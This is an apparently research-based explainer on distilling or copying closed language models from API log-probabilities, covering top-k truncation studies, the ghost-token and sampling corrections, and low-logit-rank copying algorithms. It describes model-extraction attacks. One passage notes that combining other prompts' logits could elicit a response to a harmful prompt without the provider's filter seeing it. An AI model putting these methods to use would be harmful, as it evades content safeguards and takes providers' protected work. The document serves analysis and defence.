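A developer could accept the answer automatically if its probability is above 90%, or send it to a person if the two best labels are close. Here the top label is above 90% and well ahead of the second. Dong also uses logprobs to suggest the next word as someone types, and to check whether a system's answers draw on the documents it retrieved. In that check, answers had the highest average logprob when the system had found relevant documents.

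These uses need only a few likely tokens and no logit bias, so a provider can support most confidence scoring without letting customers choose which tokens to see. But it is hard to do this without also helping distillers, who rely on the same top-k list.

Google's support for log-probabilities still depends on which interface a customer uses. A report titled *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* says the newer Interactions API has no logprob fields, although the older method on Vertex AI does. The omission could be a security decision or an unfinished feature.

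### Provider settings in late 2026

The table gives the most recent date that supports each entry. "Unconfirmed" means that the setting may or may not exist.

| Provider | Logprobs returned | Largest k | Logit bias accepted | Reasoning models excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on some models and only for output tokens (October 2026) | 20 (October 2026) | Yes, from −100 to 100 on supported models (October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra excluded (September 2026); GPT-5.1 to 5.4 return them with reasoning off (user tests, 2026); GPT-6.2 unconfirmed (November 2026) |
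| Google, Gemini on Vertex AI | Yes (March 2026) | 20 (July 2025) | Unconfirmed (March 2026) | Not all: Dong's example uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason (July 2025) |
| Anthropic | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | No (March 2024); current setting unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |
| xAI | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |
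| DeepSeek | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |

The OpenAI row combines models with different rules. OpenAI describes all the settings on one reference page and warns that support varies, especially among newer reasoning models. A developer who reads only the entry for top_logprobs could wrongly conclude that GPT-6 Astra returns 20 tokens. The logit bias entry explains that the API adds the bias before sampling, but not that the bias leaves the returned list unchanged, which Hayase and colleagues reported in describing the March 2024 change.

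The March 2026 date for Google comes from Google Cloud's documentation, which describes one field that turns logprobs on and another that sets the number of tokens. The limit of 20 comes from Dong's earlier announcement, so Google may have changed it since.

### Companies that host open models

When a model's weights are public, restrictions on logprobs have a different purpose, if any. Many companies run open models on their own servers and charge for API access, which spares customers from running the expensive hardware that large models need. These companies have no secret output layer to protect, because anyone can download it.

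Weights & Biases, which sells tools for building and running AI models, lists logit bias, logprobs and top_logprobs together in an API specification from May 2026. That doesn't prove that logit bias changes the returned logprobs, as it did at OpenAI before March 2024. For an open model, the difference matters little to a distiller with suitable hardware, who can run the model and read every logit directly.

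The same applies to the models whose weights DeepSeek and Mistral have released. Their API settings determine how convenient distillation is for customers without the hardware to run the models, but anyone who has it can get the full distribution. When a company privately fine-tunes an open model, its changes to the weights are not public, so returned logprobs could still reveal something the company wants to keep secret.

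## 2025: training a student on top-k probabilities

Since OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returns, its customers have been able to get log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens at each position, up to 20. Google has the same limit. Two questions for distillation are whether a student learns more from these 20 probabilities than from text alone, and how much it loses without the rest of the distribution.

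Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who had the teacher's weights and discarded most of the probabilities to save storage. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing Llama 3's full distributions over a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes. By saving only a short list of probabilities for each position, a laboratory can run the teacher once and train many students on the results. API customers receive the same kind of list, so much of this work applies to them too. The main difference is that someone with the weights can score any text, while OpenAI returns logprobs only for text its own model has written.

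### Short lists can be worse than no distillation

Anshumann and colleagues at Samsung studied pre-training, in which a model learns from scratch on a large body of text. They trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text. One student learned from the text alone, with the actual next token as the target. Another learned from the full distribution of a three-billion-parameter teacher. The rest learned from the teacher's top-k probabilities, with every other token's probability set to zero.

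The loss below is the student's average negative logprob on the actual next token, so lower is better. The calibration error is the average difference between the student's confidence and its accuracy.

| Target | Loss | Share of the gap closed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.81 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Top 3 | 3.04 | −395% | 10.6% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | −99% | 4.7% |
| Top 25 | 2.82 | −21% | 3.2% |
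| Top 50 | 2.80 | 5% | 2.2% |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 55% | 1.1% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 77% | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 100% | 0.7% |

Students trained on the probabilities of the top 25 tokens or fewer did worse than the student trained without a teacher. Using the top 300 tokens closed only about three quarters of the gap between training on text alone and full distillation. That gap is small. Reducing the loss from 2.81 to 2.75 corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 6.0% to 6.4%.

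The earlier *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) also kept only the most probable tokens. Anshumann and colleagues say that distillation made its smaller students worse, and they suspect that the truncation was the cause.

### Why the student becomes overconfident

The five-token teacher from earlier shows what goes wrong. It gives "mat" 64.1% and "sofa" 23.6%, so the top 2 hold 87.7% of the probability. Call this share M. Suppose the student already matches the teacher exactly. Full distillation would leave it alone, because the gradient p(v) − q(v) is zero for every token. If the distiller has only the top 2, the gradient becomes

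M·p(v) − q(v) for tokens on the list, and M·p(v) for all others

This comes to −0.08 on "mat", −0.03 on "sofa", +0.08 on "floor", +0.03 on "roof" and +0.004 on "moon". Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, so a student that already matches the teacher gets worse, as the logits of the two listed tokens rise and those of the other three fall. The gradient reaches zero only when "mat" has 73.1% and "sofa" has 26.9%, which are the teacher's probabilities divided by M, and the others have 0%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gives the same result for this loss.

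Rescaling the list to add up to 1 before training doesn't help, because it changes only how much weight the position gets. The student is still trained toward 73.1% and 26.9%. If the teacher is well calibrated, "mat" is the right answer 64.1% of the time, so a student that gives it 73.1% is overconfident. Anshumann and colleagues saw this overconfidence in their language models and in small image classifiers. They report that FIRST, a 2024 method that trains on a teacher's top five probabilities, also produced overconfident students, which its developers corrected for by adjusting the temperature.

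The student also loses information about rare words. When the actual next token is missing from the top-k list, a student trained on text learns to expect it, while a top-k student learns to give it less probability. In *Let the Data Decide*, Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) checked a billion tokens of training text against a large DeepSeek model and found that the actual next token was outside the model's top 16 at 6.5% of positions and outside its top 256 at 1.2%.

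### Using the leftover probability

Anshumann and colleagues tried three ways of handling the missing 12.3%. The simplest was to spread it evenly over the vocabulary. With 50 tokens per position, this fixed the calibration but raised the loss from 2.80 to 2.85, because the real tail probabilities are far from even.

A better option is to treat all the unlisted tokens as one extra token, called a ghost token. In the example, the target becomes 64.1% for "mat", 23.6% for "sofa" and 12.3% for everything else together. The student can divide the 12.3% among those other tokens in any way. This lowered the loss to 2.77 with the same 50 tokens. An API customer can do this too, because subtracting the listed probabilities from 100% gives the total for the unlisted tokens.

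Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, give a formula that shows what the ghost token still leaves out. The full KL divergence equals the ghost-token loss plus one more term:

(1 − M) × (KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions within the tail)

If the student splits the 12.3% evenly between "floor", "roof" and "moon", the divergence within the tail is 0.38 nats. That adds about 0.05 nats (0.123 × 0.38) to the full loss, and the ghost-token loss would not correct it. Khanbayov and Kurban's 2026 paper is about the part of the gradient that top-k distillation leaves out.

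The third method gives all the leftover probability to the actual next token in the text. If that token is "floor", the target is 64.1% "mat", 23.6% "sofa" and 12.3% "floor". If it is "mat", then "mat" gets 76.4%.

| k | Loss with plain top-k | Loss with the remainder on the actual token | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | 2.81 | −5% |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 44% |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 61% |
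| 20 | 2.83 | 2.76 | 73% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 83% |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 | 97% |

The row for k = 20 matters most for today's APIs. Plain training on the top 20 probabilities was slightly worse than training on text alone, but training with the correction captured most of the benefit of full distillation.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a different mixture in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Keeping only the teacher's top 128 tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats when the student trained only on these truncated distributions. When the student's training loss was 70% distillation and 30% ordinary training on the actual next token, it came within 0.01 nats of the result with full distributions. The paper is sometimes cited for both results, which seem to conflict because they come from different settings.

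Neither correction removes the bias entirely. The table shows the average target for the five-token example, assuming the text follows the teacher's distribution.

| Token | Teacher | Plain top 2 | Remainder on the actual token | 70% top 2, 30% text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 64.1% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 70.4% |
| sofa | 23.6% | 26.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| floor | 8.7% | 0% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| roof | 3.2% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
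| moon | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both give unlisted tokens some probability, but far too little. With 128 tokens listed, the unlisted tokens' share is usually much smaller than 12.3%, so the remaining bias matters less.

Plain truncation raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats at k = 128 in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments but by only 0.02 at k = 100 in Anshumann and colleagues', and the reason isn't clear. The two groups used different text, vocabularies and models. Some of Busbridge and colleagues' teachers were small, with as few as 546 million parameters. Weaker teachers tend to spread their probability more widely, so a list of fixed length may leave out more of it.

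An API customer could in principle remove the bias by keeping the top-k probabilities as they are and adding a weight of 1 for the actual token whenever it falls outside the list. If the teacher wrote the text, "floor" turns up 8.7% of the time, so its average target is the correct 8.7%. The same holds for every other token, and the average gradient equals that of full distillation. The student's training signal for the tail is then as noisy as in ordinary text training. Anshumann and colleagues didn't test this rule, but it needs only the chosen token and the most likely alternatives, which OpenAI's API already returns on supported models.

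### Sampling instead of truncating

Anshumann and colleagues recommend drawing 50 tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution at each position, with repeats allowed, instead of taking the top k. The proportions become the target. In the five-token example, one set of draws might contain 33 "mat", 11 "sofa", 4 "floor" and 2 "roof", for a target of 66%, 22%, 8% and 4%. About one set in five would include "moon", usually once, which would give it 2%. Any single target is inaccurate, but the average over many sets approaches the teacher's exact distribution.

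In real text, 50 random draws contain about 12 different tokens, so they take about as much storage as a top-12 list but give a much better training signal. For one batch of data, the gradient from random draws was within 4 degrees of the full-distillation gradient, while the gradient from the top 12 was 58 degrees off and the gradient from the top 300 was 30 degrees off. The student trained on random draws reached a loss of 2.75, the same as with full distributions. With fewer draws, containing an average of 2.4 different tokens, the loss was 2.77. Plain truncation needed 100 tokens to match that.

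Google used a similar method for its Gemma 3 models. According to Yuan and colleagues, it sampled 256 tokens per position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled the rest.

Sampling also works through an API that returns no logprobs. The customer sends the same prompt 50 times, asks for one token at a temperature of 1 and counts the answers. The counts give the same kind of target that Anshumann and colleagues used. The method requires an API that continues the customer's text from the chosen point and doesn't restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. With a reasoning model, each answer follows different hidden reasoning, so the counts would average over all of those differences.

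Fifty calls per position is far fewer than the 1,024 that a full distribution took in 2024, even with the shortcut. The telecom training run described earlier had 2.9 million positions, so it would need 145 million calls. These would cost about $725 at the short-prompt prices of gpt-3.5-turbo and take 168 days at ten calls a second.

But it's probably a poor use of the calls. Training on text that the teacher wrote is the same method with one draw per position. Fifty calls could return 50 draws at one position or, at 1,000 tokens per call, one draw at each of 50,000 positions. The second option is noisier at each position but covers far more contexts. Anshumann and colleagues also found that the teacher's probabilities help less as the amount of training text grows. When they trained the 300-million-parameter students on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the loss was 2.48 whether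 they used text alone, random draws or full distributions. The distilled students still scored about a point higher on standard benchmarks (46.2 compared with 45.0).

### Benchmarks depend less on the tail

Short lists look better when students are judged by what they can do rather than by their loss, and most people who distill models care more about what the student can do. Anshumann and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens with Meta's Llama 3 8B as the teacher. The acceptance rate measures how often the teacher would accept a token that the student proposes. The benchmark scores are averages over several tests, and the last column shows how a much larger model graded the students' answers to instructions.

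| Target | Loss | Acceptance rate | Benchmarks | Benchmarks after instruction training | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.37 | 71.1% | 55.6 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 73.0% | 56.6 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 73.1% | 57.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| 50 random draws | 2.35 | 73.2% | 57.5 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 73.4% | 57.5 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

The top-12 student had by far the worst loss, yet it beat the text-only student on both sets of benchmarks and agreed with the teacher almost as often as the fully distilled student did. Choosing the right answer from a few options depends on which tokens the student ranks highest, and the student can learn that well from the top 12. The top-12 student came last on the graded answers. The researchers sampled these at a temperature of 1, so overconfidence and a distorted tail could affect what the student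 wrote.

Ghita and Desai, at NVIDIA, started from finished models, as most API distillers would, instead of training from scratch. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Qwen3-4B's probabilities, using about 536,000 examples that included written-out reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, students trained on all 151,936 probabilities scored 47.4%, and those trained on the top 15 scored 47.7%. Every list length in between gave nearly the same score. A second pair, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student, also showed no loss at k = 15.

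One reason is that the teacher's top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions. Ghita and Desai also used a loss that rescales both the teacher's and the student's probabilities within the list before comparing them. In the five-token example, a student that matched the teacher would have 73.1% and 26.9% after rescaling, the same as the target, so training would not change it. This loss pushes the probabilities of unlisted tokens neither up nor down. That helps a student that starts with sensible probabilities for those tokens, because it can mostly keep them, but not a student trained from scratch. The choice of loss may not have mattered much here, though, since an earlier set of runs with the other kind gave similar benchmark results.

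There are two reasons for caution. First, all the distilled students, including the one trained on full distributions, scored below the original Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, so the test can't show much about which probabilities distillation would need to improve the score. Second, the students disagreed more with the teacher's full distribution at the shortest lists, even though their scores held steady. In the terms used for model theft, truncation preserved accuracy but reduced fidelity somewhat.

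Short lists can also drop tokens that are rare but essential. Qwen3 writes one special token to open its reasoning and another to close it. In early runs, students often failed to write the closing token, so Ghita and Desai added both to every list by hand. When they tried a pair of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, students trained on the top 13 or 26 tokens never closed their reasoning properly, so the researchers couldn't score them. Students trained on the top 131 worked normally.

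Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, used distillation to restore a compressed model of about 3.2 billion parameters, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the teacher. Training on the teacher's top 100 probabilities gave nearly the same training loss as training on full distributions, and each step took 29% less time because the teacher no longer had to run. Training loss is weak evidence of quality, since a student can fit a truncated target well and still be overconfident. The best results in the paper came from matching the teacher's hidden states as well as its probabilities, which no API customer can do.

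### When text teaches more than the teacher's probabilities

Yuan and colleagues at Baidu ran the largest of these comparisons. The teacher was DeepSeek V3.1 Base, and the student had 24 billion parameters, 4.5 billion of them active for each token. The student had already gone through several rounds of pruning and distillation. They then trained versions of it on the same 100 billion tokens, using either the text alone or the teacher's top-k probabilities. They did not train a version on the teacher's full distributions.

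| Test | Before | Text alone | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.0 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.2 | 54.7 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| MATH, with four worked examples | 40.2 | 43.4 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| MATH-500, no examples, best of 16 tries | 30.0 | 60.8 | 34.5 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

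On mathematics, training on text alone beat every version of distillation, and distillation worked better with lists of 4 or 16 tokens than with longer ones. Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that long lists spread the target over too many alternatives, while mathematical reasoning needs exact tokens.

The last row probably exaggerates the effect. Before the extra training, the student solved 40% of the MATH problems with worked examples in the prompt, but only 3% of MATH-500 on a single try without them. Much of the difference may therefore come from whether a model answers in a usable form. The third row shows the same pattern, with gaps of about three points. The training text also included synthetic data, and if a strong model wrote the mathematics in it, training on that text directly could well work better than training on this teacher's probabilities for it.

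Yuan and colleagues got their best overall results by training on the actual tokens for mathematics and code and on the teacher's probabilities for everything else. Someone distilling through an API can do the same.

### Where a list of 20 falls

The table puts the main results in order of k. "Plain" means that nothing corrected for the missing tokens.

| k | Study | Teacher and student | Task | Result |
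|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 26 | Ghita and Desai | Nemotron Nano 12B, 9B | Reasoning | Students failed to close their reasoning |
| 15 | Ghita and Desai | Qwen3-4B, 1.7B | Reasoning | No loss on MMLU-Pro compared with full distributions |
| 16 | Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 Base, 24B | Continued pre-training | Worse than text on mathematics, better on facts |
| 20, plain | Anshumann and colleagues | 3B, 300M | Pre-training | Loss 0.02 nats worse than text alone |
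| 20, remainder on the actual token | Anshumann and colleagues | 3B, 300M | Pre-training | 73% of the benefit of full distributions |
| 100 | Ryskulov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 3.2B | Restoring a compressed model | Training loss nearly the same as with full distributions |
| 128, plain | Busbridge and colleagues | 546M to 7.75B, 198M to 1.82B | Pre-training | Loss 0.11 nats worse than with full distributions |
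| 128, with 30% text | Busbridge and colleagues | Same | Pre-training | Within 0.01 nats of full distributions |
| 300, plain | Anshumann and colleagues | 3B, 300M | Pre-training | 77% of the benefit of full distributions |

A limit of 20 probabilities is too low for plain top-k pre-training, but a customer has no reason to train that way, because every API answer also includes the token the model chose. With that token in the target, 20 probabilities should give a student most of what full distributions would. If the student starts from a good public model, the limit may not lower its benchmark scores at all, as long as the distiller checks that no essential token is missing from the list. A student that has to reproduce the teacher's uncertainty, or write varied text at a normal temperature, is likely to fall further short of one trained on full distributions.

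API customers avoid one problem that weight holders face, a mismatch between the teacher's training data and the text it scores. When Anshumann and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to score a web collection unlike its training data, a 300-million-parameter student gained almost nothing (a loss of 2.98, compared with 2.99 for text alone). They had to train the teacher on 50 billion tokens of that text first, which lowered the student's loss to 2.96. API customers can't retrain a closed teacher, but they avoid the mismatch because the logprobs they receive are for text that the teacher wrote.

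None of these experiments compared training on the teacher's own text with and without the accompanying probabilities, which is the choice such a customer faces. The closest comparison is still Kim and Rush's from 2016, in which the teacher's probabilities helped the smaller translation students but not the largest.

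## Late 2025 onward: learning more than one layer from logit queries

Carlini and colleagues doubted that their method could go beyond the output projection layer, W. Two later papers address that limit. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) examines how much a model's outputs can reveal about the parameters just below W. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) instead studies how a model's logits for different prompts and continuations relate to one another. Its findings led to an algorithm that learns a model's behaviour over whole texts from logit queries, but the algorithm's guarantee requires far more regularity than researchers have measured in real models.

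### Parameters that no query can reveal

Khilar built a toy model with a hidden state of 64 numbers. Just before W, the model has a nonlinear block of 32 units, and a matrix of 32 × 64 = 2,048 parameters connects the block's input to those units. The input also has 64 numbers, but the model computes them all from eight underlying numbers, so the inputs span only eight of the 64 possible dimensions.

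The matrix can therefore act on the other 56 directions in any way without affecting the output. This leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 degrees of freedom, equal to 87.5% of the matrix's parameters. Khilar varied these, and the logits stayed the same to within numerical precision. Adding two units that cancel each other out also left the logits unchanged, so a customer can't tell how many units the block has.

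The 87.5% figure follows from the choice of eight underlying numbers. If the inputs spanned all 64 directions, this freedom would disappear, so the toy model doesn't show how much of a real transformer is hidden. Khilar leaves the proof for realistic models as an open problem. Like the ambiguity in W, the hidden parameters don't matter to a distiller, only to someone who wants the original weights.

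A customer can still learn something about the block. The singular values in Khilar's toy model indicated 40 dimensions, but the hidden states varied in only about eight ways. The nonlinear block had bent them into a curved surface, much as a circle is one-dimensional but doesn't fit on a straight line. Khilar found the smaller number by examining small patches of the surface, which are nearly flat. A large gap between the two numbers suggests a bottleneck below W.

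Khilar also tested noise, one of the defences proposed by Carlini and colleagues. With random noise as large as the logits, the method still found the toy model's hidden dimension exactly, but the error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise. Noise would therefore protect W better than it protects the hidden dimension.

A researcher could also build a student around a recovered layer. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper by Gharami and colleagues on copying language models, *Clone What You Can't Steal*, whose subtitle mentions "Logit Leakage and Distillation". To test whether the layer helps, the researcher would need to train two students on the same queries, one with the recovered layer and one without it.

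### A matrix of prompts and continuations

Golowich and colleagues extended the rank argument for a single position to longer texts. In their matrix, each row is a prompt, and each column is a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the prompt followed by the continuation. As before, subtracting the average over the vocabulary makes it possible to use logprobs instead of logits.

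The table shows invented values for a model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. The first three columns have an empty continuation, and the last three have the continuation "old".

| Prompt | mat | sofa | floor | old → mat | old → sofa | old → floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Row C is the average of rows A and B. Because the hidden dimension is 2, C's first three entries had to be some linear combination of A's and B's. The same is true of its last three entries, but the output layer doesn't require the two combinations to match. With a hidden dimension of d, each continuation can add up to d to the rank, so a matrix with thousands of continuations could have a very high rank.

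If the same combination does work everywhere, a customer who knows that C is the average of A and B can predict what follows "C, old" without sending that text. Golowich and colleagues say that a model has logit rank r if no choice of prompts and continuations gives a matrix of rank higher than r. (They write d for this number, but it needn't equal the hidden dimension.)

They proved that a model with exact logit rank r is equivalent to a network that summarises the text so far in r numbers and multiplies them by one matrix to get the next token's logits. After each token, the network updates the r numbers by multiplying them by another matrix, which depends on that token and its position. Every step is linear except the softmax. Real language models are not this simple, so the practical question is how closely a low-rank matrix can approximate their logits.

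### How low the rank is in real models

Golowich and colleagues measured five open models with one to seven billion parameters. These included the transformers OLMo, Llama and Gemma, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture. For the largest tests, they took about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia articles and kept 50 likely tokens for each continuation, which gave about five billion entries. Tests with 200 tokens, or with 50 random ones, gave similar results.

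The singular values shrank roughly in proportion to i^−α, where i is a value's place in the order. The exponent α determines what happens as the matrix grows:

- If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the matrix becomes.
- If α is below 0.5, a small error requires a rank that grows with the matrix.

For OLMo-7b, the exponent α was 0.536, and most of the other trained models were also slightly above 0.5. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an α of 0.374, so the structure depends on training and not on the architecture alone. In OLMo-1b, the structure appeared early in training.

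The researchers also converted their low-rank approximations back into probabilities and measured the KL divergence from the original model. The divergence fell steadily as they raised the rank from 5 to 500, and the curve was nearly the same for smaller and larger matrices. They infer that the pattern would hold for the matrix of all possible texts, which is far too large to build.

That inference is plausible, but α is so close to 0.5 that the error falls very slowly as the rank rises. The prompts and continuations also came from different articles, so most of the combined texts were incoherent, whereas a distiller needs good predictions on coherent text.

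### Writing a continuation without sending the prompt

A second experiment tested more directly whether the method could generate coherent text. Golowich and colleagues chose 50 target prompts and expressed each as a combination of other prompts. To write a continuation, they sent the model only the other prompts, each followed by the tokens written so far. They used the target's multipliers to combine the returned logits, sampled the next token, and repeated this for 15 tokens.

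The resulting probabilities were closer to OLMo-1b's than those of an earlier training checkpoint or a version of the model given only recent text. Multipliers fitted only to the first token after each prompt predicted that token well but did much worse on later ones, so the longer continuations provided information that the first token alone did not.

The method worked even when the researchers shuffled the tokens of the other prompts into nonsense. The divergence was generally larger but still below that of every comparison method. They warn that an attacker might use this to get a response to a harmful prompt without showing that prompt to the provider's filter. However, they had calculated the multipliers by sending the target prompt itself with many continuations. They suggest that a different model might supply the multipliers, but did not test this.

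The method doesn't reduce the number of queries needed for distillation, because each new token requires a query for every prompt in the combination. It matters more as evidence that the low-rank pattern holds well enough to produce text.

### A guarantee for learning the whole model

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses this structure to design a copying algorithm. The paper assumes that the customer can send any sequence of tokens and receive the logprobs of all V possible next tokens.

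These methods need queries because collecting the model's text isn't always enough, even when the logit rank is only 2. For example, a model could write a string of random zeros and ones, followed by a final digit that usually indicates whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones. Researchers believe that no efficient method can find the secret positions from samples alone. A customer who can choose the prompt could find them by flipping one digit at a time and checking whether the probabilities for the final digit change.

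Their theorem is that an algorithm can learn a close copy of a model if a low-rank matrix approximates the model's logits closely enough on average. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size, text length and required accuracy. The measure of accuracy is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of texts. At a distance of 0.1, for example, the share of texts that mention a cat can differ between the two models by at most ten percentage points.

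The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start a short list of test continuations for each position in the text.
2. Sample many texts from the teacher, cut them off at each position, and query the logits that follow these openings and the test continuations. Choose a small basis of openings whose logits can be combined to match nearly all the others, using multipliers between −2 and 2.
3. Sample new texts and calculate the multipliers that express each one in terms of the basis, for all positions so far.
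4. Use the multipliers to predict logits after continuations that aren't on the lists. If a prediction is too far off, add that continuation to its list and return to step 2.
5. When all the predictions pass, save the logits for the basis. The copy can now write text by calculating new multipliers at each position and combining the saved logits, without querying the teacher.

Suppose the logits for C after "old" in the toy table had been 2, 0 and −2. The average of A and B would have predicted them wrongly, so the algorithm would have added "old" to the test list. Each failure reveals a direction that the existing tests did not cover. A model with logit rank r has only r independent directions, so the algorithm can fail only about r times per position, up to logarithmic factors.

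Step 3 calculates the multipliers for all positions together because updating them one token at a time could make them grow exponentially, which would amplify small errors in the logits.

The algorithm produces a store of logits and a procedure for combining them. Together these reproduce the teacher's behaviour without recovering any of its layers, so the algorithm avoids the obstacle in Khilar's toy model, where many different sets of parameters produced the same outputs.

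### The number of queries

For text length T, logit rank r, vocabulary size V and allowed distance ε, the proof gives a query count of roughly

T¹³ · r⁴ · V / ε⁴

multiplied by constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem itself states a looser bound, with V⁴ in place of V.

| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Double the logit rank | 16 times as many queries |
| Halve the allowed distance | 16 times as many queries |
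| Double the text length | 8,192 times as many queries |

For texts of only 20 tokens, a rank of 500, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10³⁶ queries. By comparison, collecting full distributions at a billion positions would have taken about a trillion calls to a 2024 API. The formula gives a worst-case upper limit, so the algorithm might need far fewer queries in practice.

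A more serious problem is that real models don't meet the theorem's condition. The average error of the low-rank approximation has to be below about r^−9.5, considering only its dependence on the rank r. In tests on OLMo2-1b, the error fell in proportion to about r^−0.1. At a rank of 500, these expressions are about 10⁻²⁶ and 0.54. Raising the rank widens the gap, because doubling it makes the requirement about 700 times stricter but reduces the measured error by only 7%. Longer texts and larger vocabularies also make the condition stricter. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on rank.

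The researchers ran a simplified version of the method on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy wrote mostly readable sentences, though in one a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". They present this as a demonstration, giving sample stories but no measured distance from the original model.

The copy could be larger than the teacher, even for a model this small. The full algorithm stores a logit for every token after every opening in the basis. With 4,000 openings and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, that would be 40 million numbers for each position in the text. An ordinary student model doesn't need this storage, and ordinary distillation already works on real models, although without this kind of guarantee.

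### What a top-k API would withhold

An API that returns only 20 logprobs doesn't meet the assumption of full logits. The customer can't subtract the average over the vocabulary without knowing the other logprobs, and can't compare the same tokens across prompts if each prompt returns a different list. OpenAI's customers can no longer use logit bias to fill in the missing values.

The algorithm also joins the start of one sampled text to the end of another, sometimes with an arbitrary token between them. The API therefore has to accept any sequence of tokens and predict what comes next. An interface that returns logprobs only for the model's reply to a message doesn't do this.

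Someone with the teacher's weights can answer all these queries on their own hardware, but has little reason to use the algorithm because they already have the model.

If an API returns only text, a customer could estimate the logits by counting how often each token appears in repeated samples, but unlikely tokens almost never appear. If logits range up to 10 above or below their average, Golowich and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

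A high temperature would help. In the five-token example, a temperature of 10 raises the probability of "moon" from 0.4% to 14.9%, so a customer would see it often and could calculate its original logit. This works only if the API permits such temperatures, and GPT-6 Astra's does not. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether any efficient algorithm could learn these models from ordinary samples at prompts the customer chooses.

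## 2026: what truncated probabilities leave undetermined

A customer with 20 logprobs per position can't run Golowich and colleagues' copying algorithm but can still train an ordinary student. The result depends on how the loss treats tokens outside the list. Khanbayov and Kurban analysed the kind of loss that Ghita and Desai used, which rescales each model's probabilities for the listed tokens to add up to 1 (renormalisation) before comparing the two models. This loss leaves part of the student's distribution unconstrained.

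### Two students with the same loss

The example in Khanbayov and Kurban has a vocabulary of twelve tokens, of which the distiller keeps four. Student A matches the teacher exactly. Student B is the same model with the logits of the four kept tokens lowered by ln 6, or about 1.79.

| | Four kept tokens | Other eight tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student A | 40%, 20%, 12%, 8% | 20% |
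| Student B | 20%, 10%, 6%, 4% | 60% |
| All three after renormalisation | 50%, 25%, 15%, 10% | (dropped) |

Lowering all four logits by the same amount keeps the four tokens' probabilities in the same proportions, so both students have a loss of zero. But student B's tail mass has risen from 0.20 to 0.60. It gives each kept token half the teacher's probability and every other token three times the teacher's probability. Its KL divergence from the teacher over the full vocabulary is therefore 0.8 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 3, or 0.335 nats. If it generated text at a temperature of 1, it would choose a token from outside the list 60% of the time.

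### What the loss can't correct

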